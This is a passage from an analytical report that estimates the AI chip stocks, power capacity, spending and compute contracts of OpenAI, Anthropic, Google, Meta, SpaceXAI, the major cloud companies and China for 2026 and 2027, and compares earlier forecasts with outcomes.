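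The estimates below are based on OpenAI using GB200s in 2026. Its 2027 range runs from GB200s alone to the half-Rubin mix. The top of Anthropic's 2027 range includes 1 GW of Rubins.

| | Power (GW) | Estimated stock (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2026 | 4.8–6 | 5.3–6.7 million |
| Anthropic, end of 2026 | 3.5–5 | 3.3–4.8 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2027 | 12 | 14–22 million |
| Anthropic, end of 2027 | 7–9.5 | 7–12 million |

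Dean's forecast of 15 to 20 million H100e from 10 GW implies 1,500 to 2,000 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI could reach that ratio in 2027 only if Rubins made up a large share of its chips and were counted by their 8-bit performance.

### Whether OpenAI can pay for 12 gigawatts

OpenAI's spending gives an independent check on the 2026 estimate. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI. Its bills were running at about $24 billion a year at the end of 2025. For smooth growth from that rate to add up to $50 billion over the year, the rate has to reach about $90 billion by December:

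($90 billion − $24 billion) ÷ ln(90 ÷ 24) = about $50 billion

OpenAI seems to have paid $1.70 per H100e-hour in 2025. At that price, $90 billion a year would rent 6 million H100e, which is in the middle of the range derived from power. Epoch AI reports that prices per GPU-hour rose about 30% in early 2026. If OpenAI had to pay 30% more for all its compute, the same money would rent only 4.7 million H100e, but its multi-year contracts protect it from most of that increase.

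OpenAI may also have spent more than Brockman said. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) describes a sharp rise in spending in the second half of the year. The company was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, well above its forecasts, and another $40 billion in 2027.

It is less clear that OpenAI can pay for 12 GW in 2027. The company plans for revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Growth at a constant rate between those figures would bring in about $64 billion in 2027. Adding the $40 billion of cash burn gives $104 billion to spend. The same calculation for 2026 gives $81 billion, of which $31 billion would go to things other than compute if Brockman's figure is right. If those costs don't rise, OpenAI would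 have about $73 billion for compute in 2027.

That would not quite cover the chips OpenAI should already have by then. Renting 5.3 million H100e for a year at $1.70 an hour each costs about $78 billion. To reach 14 million by December 2027, OpenAI would also have to pay for an average of 3.7 million more during the year. Dean expected the cost of an H100e to fall by 40% between 2025 and 2027. If rental prices for new chips fell as much, to $1.02 an hour, the additional chips would cost $33 billion, bringing the total to about $111 billion.

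OpenAI would therefore need revenue of around $100 billion in 2027 to afford 14 million H100e without burning more cash than it expects. That is 2.8 times its planned revenue for 2026. Such growth is possible, because OpenAI was on course to grow by the same factor in 2026, from $13 billion in 2025. But $100 billion is over 50% more than it would earn in 2027 if its revenue grew steadily toward its own 2030 target. The 22 million H100e in the half-Rubin case would cost even more, unless Rubin's price per H100e turns out to be very low.

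OpenAI raised its planned compute spending through 2030 from about $600 billion in February (Reuters, *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO*, 2026) to $856 billion in July (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). Its expected revenue also rose, so its projected cash burn through 2030 fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion. The $122 billion it raised in March could still run out in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware.

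### Anthropic's spending and cash

Anthropic's IPO filing gives better evidence than anything OpenAI has published. Anthropic spent $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Apparently, $5 billion of the third-quarter spending went to short-term capacity, which costs Anthropic much more than capacity under multi-year contracts.

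At $1.20 to $1.70 per H100e-hour, the other $5 billion paid for 1.3 to 1.9 million H100e. If the short-term capacity cost $3 per H100e-hour, it added nearly 0.8 million, for a total of 2.1 to 2.7 million around mid-August. Smooth growth from 1.19 million at the end of 2025 would give about 2.2 million by then if the stock reaches 3.3 million (3.5 GW) at the end of 2026, or 2.8 million if it reaches 4.8 million (5 GW). The spending therefore fits 3.5 GW slightly better than 5 GW.

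The $3 price is an assumption, but Anthropic has clearly been willing to pay a premium. An earlier issue of Parekh's *AI* newsletter (2026) reports that Anthropic's May deal with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month. If this paid for only the 280,000 H100e of Colossus 1, the price would be $6.10 per H100e-hour. The deal also covers part of Colossus 2, so the actual price is lower.

Anthropic can probably pay for its 2027 plans. A chip stock that grows from 3.3 million H100e to about 9 million during the year would cost $60 billion to $85 billion at $1.20 to $1.70 per H100e-hour. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. It also held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, citing the filing. In November it was raising $63 billion of debt and preparing a share offering that could raise $100 billion,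 according to The Indian Express.

Anthropic's growth has slowed. Annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, but quarterly revenue rose by only about 45% between the second quarter and the third. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay for these deals after 2027.

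### What Anthropic has contracted

Press reports have put Anthropic's compute commitments at $517 billion, $518 billion, about $800 billion and about $900 billion, but these totals measure different things. Reporters at The Information reached the $517 billion figure in September by adding up announced deals. Parekh notes that this figure is an upper limit, and that the deals cover at least 14.8 GW signed since October 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* took its figure from a confidential draft of the prospectus, which listed minimum spending with six partners. About 80% of that spending was either non-cancellable or owed whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

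Anthropic's public filing in October covered more deals. Tom's Hardware put their total at $782 billion to $807 billion by adding together minimums, maximums and estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating a similar estimate of $807 billion as a fixed liability. Anthropic later filled in its own total for purchase commitments and leases, which was $900.9 billion according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half of this is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $110 billion a year.

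The amounts and cancellation terms in the next table come from the filing, as Tom's Hardware lists them. Most of the capacities come from separate announcements, so the two may not cover exactly the same chips:

- The Google capacity comes from Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025).
- The Broadcom capacity comes from Exame's *OpenAI diz a investidores que superou Anthropic em poder computacional* (2026).
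- The Amazon capacity comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* and Epoch AI.
- The AMD capacity comes from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).
- The CoreWeave amount comes from capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.
- The remaining capacities come from Parekh.

| Supplier | Chips | Capacity | Start | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
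| Google | TPUs | up to 1 million chips, well over 1 GW | 2026 | at least $114.5 billion to 2033 | only if Google breaches the contract |
| Broadcom, with Google | TPUs | 3.5 GW | some in 2026, more from 2027 | about $161.2 billion in leases | only on default |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | up to 5 GW, about 1 GW of it in 2026 | 2026 | at least $110 billion to 2036 | only if Amazon breaches the contract |
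| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | about 1 GW | November 2026 | at least $44.9 billion to 2033 | only on a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | May 2026, complete in December | up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale and Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | at least 460 MW | not given | about $86 billion into 2033 and 2034 | mostly not |
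| AMD | AMD GPUs | up to 2 GW | 2027 | more than $20 billion | only if AMD breaches the contract |
| CoreWeave | not given | not given | not given | $6.8 billion | not given |

Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is the least secure. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which is $37 billion a year and almost as much as its whole compute bill in the third quarter. At $3 per H100e-hour, $37 billion a year would rent about 1.4 million H100e, a large part of Anthropic's stock at the end of 2026. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that the fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel. If SpaceXAI cancelled, Anthropic would have three months to replace the chips.

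Elon Musk said in November that Anthropic would most probably want to rent another 10 GW from SpaceX. But neither company has announced a contract, and Musk gave no delivery dates, so a forecast for 2027 should not include this capacity.

Other agreements overlap with those in the table. Anthropic has a $50 billion plan with Fluidstack for data centres in Texas and New York. It has also leased 401 MW in Kentucky from TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, for delivery across 2027 and 2028. Adding these data centres to the chip orders would count the same gigawatts twice, because the buildings need chips to fill them. Augment reports that Anthropic will put leased TPUs in sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

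A binding contract also doesn't guarantee delivery by a given date. Better Data Center Project could link only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of Anthropic's 15 GW to specific sites, and expects that capacity to be online in 2028. The large cloud companies may supply some of the rest from sites that outsiders can't connect to Anthropic. Even so, Anthropic would reach 9.5 GW by the end of 2027 only if nearly every site opened early, so 7 GW looks more likely.

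### What OpenAI has announced

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June and then postponed the offering, so outsiders can't read its contracts as they can Anthropic's. The table lists OpenAI's larger announcements. The 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*. *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, also from The Decoder, gives the Amazon figure, and *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the newest deal.

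| Partner | What it supplies | Capacity | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | data centres | 4.5 GW | 2025 |
| Nvidia | chips | at least 10 GW | 2025 |
| Broadcom | custom chips | 10 GW | 2025 |
| AMD | chips | up to 6 GW | 2025 |
| Amazon | cloud capacity | 2 GW | early 2026 |
| SB Energy, part of SoftBank | a data-centre campus | 10 GW | August 2026 |

These figures total more than 42 GW, but 26 GW of that is chips and the rest is mainly data centre capacity to house them. The total would count an AMD chip in an Oracle data centre twice, once under each company. OpenAI also rents from Microsoft, its main supplier in 2024, and from CoreWeave and Google.

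In April OpenAI said it had secured 10 GW in the United States, years before its 2029 target, and had contracted 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days. This is probably the best public figure for its firm capacity, although "secured" doesn't mean the sites are running. To have 12 GW by the end of 2027, OpenAI would need all of those sites in service along with some newer ones. The SB Energy campus can contribute very little by then, because OpenAI only leased it in August and Abilene took more than two years to reach 0.8 GW.

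OpenAI has also changed some of its plans, pausing a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropping one in Norway. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, once spoke of a commitment to spend $1.4 trillion on 30 GW, and OpenAI still told investors in April that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030. If it had 12 GW at the end of 2027, it would need to grow only about 1.4-fold a year to reach 30 GW three years later.

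Given the money and the sites, 12 GW seems closer to OpenAI's best case than to a middle estimate. At 10 GW, the same calculation gives 11.5 million H100e with GB200s, or about 17 million if Rubins fill half of the 2027 capacity.

### How long the two companies can outgrow the world

OpenAI's and Anthropic's chip stocks have grown faster than the world's total stock by taking up a larger share of it. Epoch AI argues that this can't go on for long, because their share has a limit. It calls the remaining share "headroom."

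In its illustration the two companies start with 20% of the world's running AI compute. Their stock quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third a year:

share after n years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ⁿ

The two companies' combined share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and just over 80% after five. From then on, they can't grow much faster than total supply. Assuming chips take a quarter to go into service, the five largest developers already had 38% of the chips in service at the end of 2025. If all five grew at the same rate as these two, their share would reach 100% in less than three and a half years.

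To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the whole world's stock to quadruple every year. Epoch AI says that capital expenditure would have to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. By its figures, companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024, while the hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew by about 70%. A dollar therefore bought roughly 1.6 times as much compute, and at that rate of improvement, spending would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year for compute to quadruple. Over the longer term, chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective a year, and at that rate spending would have to roughly triple annually.

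Epoch AI assumes AI capital expenditure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If that spending then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach nearly $16 trillion in 2030, or 13% of the world's 2025 economic output of $118 trillion. This would be affordable only if economic growth accelerated dramatically.

The estimates for 2026 and 2027 are consistent with the argument so far, though both growth rates are lower than in the illustration. The comparison below again assumes that chips take a quarter to go into service.

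| End of | OpenAI and Anthropic (H100e) | World, running (H100e) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.9 million | 16 million | 18% |
| 2026 | 8.6–11.5 million | 38 million | 23–30% |
| 2027 | 21–34 million | 88 million | 24–39% |

If their share grew by a third a year from 18%, it would be 24% at the end of 2026 and 33% at the end of 2027, both within these ranges. Most of the room to grow would remain at the end of 2027, so a shortage of chips to rent from others should not stop either company from growing before then.

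OpenAI and Anthropic's growth could slow because other customers have reserved much of the remaining capacity under long contracts. Buying them out can be expensive, as Anthropic's rent for Colossus shows. If OpenAI also failed to raise its revenue fast enough, the two companies' chip stocks could grow only as fast as the world's, leaving most of the remaining capacity to others. The slowdown that Epoch AI predicts would then come earlier and for a different reason.

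Chips could also improve faster than the argument assumes. A Rubin does three and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a GB200 GPU. If the price per H100e fell by nearly the same factor, fourfold growth would need a much smaller increase in spending. But the gain is much smaller at 16 bits, and one unusually large step would only delay the problem. The stock would keep growing even in a slowdown, because companies with flat spending would still add chips every year, and each generation would be faster than the last.

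The argument also depends on demand staying ahead of supply. In early December The Information ran a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which conflicts with the rising rents Nvidia described in November. If rents are falling, OpenAI and Anthropic can rent more chips for the same money in 2027 and take a larger share of the world's stock sooner. But cloud companies that can't rent out the servers they have will order fewer new ones, and the stock would grow more slowly.

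## Projected stocks of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, the cloud companies and China

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from a small group of owners. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch excluded the first quarter of 2026 from this comparison because the data were not final, so the projections below start from December 2025.

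Google owned about 5.0 million H100e, three-quarters of that in its own TPUs. An article on longform.social, using the same dataset, puts Microsoft at just under 3.5 million, Amazon at roughly 2.5 million, Meta at 2.25 million and Oracle at just over 1 million. These totals leave out the custom chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves and make in small numbers.

Apart from Google, the hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia. Nvidia doesn't publish sales by customer, but it reports that hyperscalers provide a little over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that share among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital expenditure (capex). It estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%.

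A company's share of revenue slightly understates its share of chips, because the largest buyers pay 5–10% less. If buyers with a share h of the market get a discount d, then:

chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a 10% discount, this comes to 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 6% more chips.

### Projecting the hyperscalers from their spending

The hyperscalers publish their capex plans but not their chip orders, so the simplest projection multiplies the chips each company bought in 2025 by the growth in its capex. Like the combined estimate for the world, this assumes that chips are a constant share of capex and that an H100e costs the same in 2026 as in 2025.

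For Google, Epoch AI estimates 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024, so the company bought about 3.6 million in 2025. Its capex that year was about $90 billion. For 2026 it expects $195 billion to $205 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*:

3.6 million × (200 ÷ 90) = 8.0 million H100e bought in 2026

5.0 million + 8.0 million = 13 million H100e at the end of 2026

Chip orders lead to a similar estimate. Some analysts forecast more than 4 million TPUs for 2026, and Epoch AI expects about 600,000 of them to go to Anthropic. If the other 3.4 million were all TPUv7s, they would equal 7.8 million H100e. Nvidia chips might add 1.5 million, but the total would be lower if some of the TPUs were older models.

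The projections for the other companies use rougher inputs. Nvidia shipped roughly 9 million H100e in 2025, judging from its cumulative total of over 13 million and Epoch AI's statement that it shipped almost three times as many in 2025 as in 2024.

- **Microsoft** bought about 2.1 million H100e in 2025, counting some AMD chips. Its capex rises from about $110 billion to $170 billion.
- **Amazon** bought about 1.7 million, half of it in Trainium2 chips. Much of its capex goes to warehouses, so the projection uses the combined growth of the four largest spenders. They spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.
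- **Meta** bought about 1.6 million, and its capex rises from $72 billion to about $140 billion.
- **Oracle** bought about 0.7 million. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) puts the latest quarterly spending of all five at $230.4 billion, which leaves Oracle a little over $20 billion. It spent about $35 billion in all of 2025, so the projection assumes 2.2-fold growth.

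The one outside estimate for 2027 comes from Bank of America, which thinks hyperscaler capex could reach $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That is about 1.6 times what the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026, or 1.4 times if the bank also counted Oracle. The low end of the 2027 range below uses the 1.4 multiple and a constant price per H100e, while the high end uses 1.6 and the one-quarter fall in cost that Dean expected for 2027.

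| Owner | End of 2025 (H100e) | Bought in 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 8.0 million | 13 million | 24–30 million |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 3.2 million | 6.7 million | 11–14 million |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 3.1 million | 5.6 million | 10–12 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 3.1 million | 5.4 million | 10–12 million |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 1.5 million | 2.6 million | 5–6 million |

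The five companies would buy about 19 million H100e in 2026, or 70% of the world's purchases. Nvidia's accounts are roughly consistent with this estimate. If Nvidia made two-thirds of the year's 27 million H100e and sold 56% of them to hyperscalers, as its autumn revenue implies, the hyperscalers would have bought 10 million from Nvidia. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs could plausibly supply the other 9 million. By the end of 2027, the five companies' share of the world's stock would fall to about two-thirds, because Nvidia's smaller customers have been growing faster.

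The 2026 figures are fairly reliable, since the four largest companies had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Only Microsoft has recently cut its spending plan, by $5 billion in October. Fitzgerald attributes the cut to third parties delivering capacity late, so Microsoft will probably still get those chips, but later.

Spending in 2027 is much less certain. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects a significant increase. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion and run past 2031. But Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they earned in the third quarter. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion, its second in a row, and analysts expect more shortfalls until the autumn of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock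 Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS. A cut would slow the growth in the number of chips these companies hold, but not stop it. If Google bought only as many H100e in 2027 as in 2026, it would still have 21 million at the end of 2027.

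### Enough chips for OpenAI?

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out much of their AI compute. Microsoft and Amazon also run their own AI labs, but Epoch AI thinks these use much less compute than Google's or Meta's. The projections for all three companies therefore help to test the projections for the developers that rent from them.

Microsoft and Oracle, two of OpenAI's main suppliers, would together own 16 to 19 million H100e at the end of 2027. About 13 to 15 million would be running, given the usual one-quarter delay before chips go into service. The 14 million H100e projected for OpenAI at 12 GW would take nearly all of that, and both suppliers have other customers. OpenAI also has other suppliers, but this is another reason to treat 12 GW as its best case.

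Oracle may also grow faster than its past spending suggests. It has agreed to supply OpenAI with 4.5 GW of capacity. Filling that capacity with GB200s would take about 5.4 million H100e, roughly Oracle's whole projected stock.

CoreWeave is the largest of the specialised AI clouds, or neoclouds. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, of which 780,000 were running on 850 MW. CoreWeave forecasts about 1.7 GW for the end of 2026. If the additional 850 MW all powered GB200s, its running stock would reach about 1.8 million H100e.

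### What Google and Meta leave for their laboratories

Google DeepMind had about 46% of Google's running chips at the end of 2025. Alphabet's chief financial officer expected Google Cloud's share of machine-learning compute to rise from about half to just over half in 2026, which would leave DeepMind's share almost unchanged.

About 80% of Google's chips should be running at the end of 2026. This is more than Epoch AI's 69% for 2025, because Google's stock grew more slowly and a smaller part of it is new:

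13 million × 80% × 46% = 4.8 million H100e for DeepMind

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 32% to 67%, which would give it 3.3 to 7.0 million chips at the end of 2026. That is roughly as many as Anthropic or OpenAI would have, and nobody outside Google can say which of the three would have the most.

Google's managers said on a call in July 2026 that frontier AI development has first claim on TPUs, ahead of Search, YouTube and Google Cloud, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In the meantime, Google rents capacity from third parties such as SpaceX to serve large cloud customers, although this costs more in the short term. Since Google is renting expensive chips for its customers, it is probably not leaving DeepMind short of chips, so DeepMind's share may have risen.

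TPUs sold to outsiders don't count towards Google's stock, and they use factory capacity that could have supplied its own data centres. Google recorded a small amount of revenue from these sales in 2026 and expects much more in 2027.

If Meta Superintelligence Labs keeps its 52% share of Meta's running chips, it would have about 2.2 million H100e in Meta-owned chips at the end of 2026. It is hard to tell from Meta's accounts how much capacity its newest sites add. Outside investors will own part of Hyperion, one of its largest projects, so Meta's capex may not include the project's full cost.

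Meta's laboratory also uses rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that the contracts Meta signed in 2025 come to $7 billion to $8 billion a year at full rate: $2.3 billion for CoreWeave, $1.6 billion for Google, $0.6 billion for Nebius and perhaps $3.3 billion for Oracle, whose contract Meta has not confirmed. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, $7.5 billion a year pays for about 640,000 H100e. If all this capacity were running by December 2026, the laboratory would have about 2.9 million H100e in total. Epoch AI notes that Meta may start selling some of its own capacity, which would reduce that total.

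| Laboratory | End of 2025 (H100e) | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 4.8 million (3.3–7.0) | 9–11 million (6–16) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 2.9 million (2–4) | about 5 million (3–8) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.5–0.8 million | 2–4 million |

The ranges in brackets reflect uncertainty about each laboratory's share of its parent company's chips. The SpaceXAI figures come from a different calculation because the main uncertainty there is how many of its chips it rents out.

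### SpaceXAI as a landlord

SpaceX reported 1.4 GW of "nameplate" compute for the second quarter of 2026, up from 1 GW in the first quarter and 400 MW before that, according to The State of AI. Epoch AI found only 1.3 GW of IT power at the two Colossus sites as late as November, so SpaceX may have been counting facility power or equipment that was not yet running. The two sites together held about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI puts SpaceX's target for Colossus 2 alone at about 1.4 million H100e, and reaching it would bring the total for both sites to about 1.7 million.

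SpaceXAI can't use all of these chips, because Anthropic rents a large part of them. At $3 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's full rent of about $37 billion a year would be enough to rent every chip SpaceX had in November, so the real price must be higher. At $4.50, Anthropic would rent about 0.9 million H100e and leave SpaceXAI with 0.5 to 0.8 million. SpaceXAI would then finish 2026 with about as many chips for its own models as it had a year earlier, although SpaceX would own nearly three times as many. The capacity Google rents would reduce SpaceXAI's share further.

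SpaceX intends to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua, and the 2027 money is for the Colossus data centres. Meta spent about $45,000 of capex for each H100e it bought in 2025. If that cost has fallen by a quarter, $278 billion would buy about 8 million H100e.

SpaceX is unlikely to manage that in one year. Its AI business had revenue of only $2.6 billion in the second quarter, and its main turbine supplier expected to have just over 1.1 GW running for it by mid-2027. If SpaceX spends half the planned amount, it would own nearly 6 million H100e at the end of 2027. If it adds only another gigawatt of GB200s, it would own about 3 million.

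Elon Musk's older target implies stocks within this range. In 2025 he said that xAI would have 50 million H100e within five years (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk doubles down on goal of 50 million H100 equivalent GPUs*). To get there from 0.55 million at the end of 2025, its stock would have to multiply by about 2.5 to 2.7 each year, reaching about 1.4 million at the end of 2026 and 3 to 4 million at the end of 2027. SpaceX is on that path so far, but mostly as Anthropic's supplier.

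### China

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia chips bought through official channels account for about 400,000 of this. Most of the rest comes from Huawei, which overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute during 2025 after the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The comparison uses rated speeds, and Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made.

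The 5% excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. The known cases are much smaller. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million of Nvidia servers, and possibly $2.5 billion. At about $20,000 per H100e, even $2.5 billion would buy only 125,000 H100e. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered. Either most smuggling goes undetected or the true figure is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

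There is no good public forecast of China's stock for 2026 and 2027, so the table builds one from its parts.

| Source of chips | Stock at end of 2025 (H100e) | Added in 2026 | Added in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted Nvidia sales | 0.4 million | close to none | 0–1 million |
| Huawei and other domestic makers | about 0.6 million | 0.8–1.6 million | 1.0–3.2 million |
| Smuggling | 0.3–1.6 million | 0.15–0.8 million | 0.15–0.8 million |
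| Total stock at end of year | 1.3–2.6 million | 2.3–5.0 million | 3.4–10 million |

**Permitted sales.** The American government has licensed exports of the H200 to China, but Nvidia had not shipped any by January 2026. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 still excludes data-centre computing sales to China. A single political decision could change this part of the projection more than any other. A million H200s in 2027 could match a year of China's domestic production.

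**Domestic production.** IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would hold 21 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, counting Blackwell chips at 8 bits. If American companies got most of the 27 million H100e sold that year, that ratio implies that Chinese factories made about 1 to 1.3 million. The table uses a slightly wider range to allow for error. Its 2027 figures assume that production grows by 25% to 100%, which is a guess. Dean expected China to produce chips in large quantities by 2027, but with quality about three years behind Nvidia's.

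The table assumes that smuggling continues at the same yearly pace as in 2024 and 2025. Stricter enforcement could slow it, but each smuggled Blackwell counts for about two and a half of the H100s that smugglers used to carry.

On these figures, China would have 5–11% of the world's stock at the end of 2026 and 3–9% a year later. The range is wide mainly because uncertainty about later supply adds to uncertainty about the starting stock, which nobody knows to within a factor of two. The high case for 2027 also requires fast domestic growth, continued smuggling and new export licences.

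Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. American rules ban the sale of the most advanced chips to them but do not stop them from using those chips remotely, as LaC News24 notes. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses Oracle's AI cloud, and Oracle's data centres for Chinese customers are reportedly outside China. Dean guessed that Chinese companies used about half of the compute owned outside the United States and China at the end of 2024, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. That would have been 4–5% of the world's total. If the share is now 2–4%, renting abroad adds 1 to 2 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 2 to 4 million at the end of 2027.

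All of China would then have 3 to 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, about as many as OpenAI alone. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and many smaller companies would have to share them.

### How earlier forecasts of company holdings did

Two earlier projections show where such estimates tend to fail. One set of estimates, posted online in late 2024, put Nvidia's 2025 sales at 2 million Hopper and 5 million Blackwell GPUs. With each Blackwell counted as 2.2 H100s, the total was 13 million H100e, which was about 40% too high.

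Its assumptions imply that Microsoft would finish 2025 with 2.6 to 2.8 million H100e, Google with 3.2 to 3.7 million, Meta with about 2.1 million and xAI with 0.5 to 1.0 million. The figures for Meta and xAI were about right. Microsoft and Google had more than expected, even though Nvidia sold less than expected.

The forecast came within about 10% of the number of chips Microsoft actually bought from Nvidia that year, because two errors largely offset each other. It gave Microsoft 14% of Nvidia's chips by computing speed instead of 21%, but it overestimated Nvidia's total. The shortfall in Microsoft's projected stock came mostly from underestimating the chips it already had.

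The forecast put Google's Nvidia purchases in 2025 at 0.75 million H100e, close to the 0.80 million in Epoch AI's later figures. But it underestimated Google's TPUs, assuming the company would add 1.5 million H100e when it added 2.8 million. It also underestimated Amazon's own chips, allowing for about 0.2 million H100e when the true figure was around 0.9 million. Both errors involved chips that the companies design for themselves, which can't be estimated from Nvidia's revenue.

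The other forecast is Dean's, from April 2025. The table adds the purchases he expected in 2025 to the stocks he estimated for the end of 2024. He did not state Amazon's 2024 share, which is 16% by subtraction.

| Owner | Dean, end of 2025 (H100e) | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Share of world, Dean | Share of world, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 million | 5.0 million | 22% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 3.5 million | 19% | 17% |
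| Amazon | 3.6 million | 2.5 million | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | 15% | 12% |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 1.5 million | 0.55 million | 8% | 3% |

His world total of 18 million was only 10% too low, so nearly all the error was in how he divided it. His worst estimate was for xAI, at almost three times the real figure, because he accepted its announcement of $30 billion in server spending. That error is a good reason to be skeptical of SpaceX's $278 billion for 2027. He also underestimated Google's TPUs, as the 2024 forecast did.

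Dean expected Google, Microsoft and Amazon each to own 18% of the world's compute at the end of 2027, and Meta and xAI 9% each. His total of 100 million H100e still looks good, but on the projections above Google would have about 27%, Microsoft 12%, Amazon and Meta 11% each, and SpaceX 3–6%. Google's share rose to 25% in 2025 and is still rising, whereas Dean thought it would shrink because Google already had so many chips.

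His forecast for Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, may prove more accurate than his forecast for Google as a whole. He expected Google to devote 90% of its compute to advanced AI by the end of 2027, which would be 16% of the world's total. The 90% share seems unlikely because Google gives half its machine-learning compute to cloud customers. But Google owns far more compute than he expected, so DeepMind could reach about 12% of the world's total with less than half of Google's chips.

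## From a chip stock to a training run

If OpenAI reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027, it could have about 14 million H100e. Most of these chips will be used to serve customers, produce training data or test research ideas, and they will be spread across many buildings, so OpenAI won't train a single model on all of them. The size of the largest training run depends on how many chips a developer can free for one model, and for how long.

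### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024. Epoch AI attributes about $5 billion of that to research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion to inference. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. OpenAI reported $1 billion of research compute as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, for a total of $2 billion.

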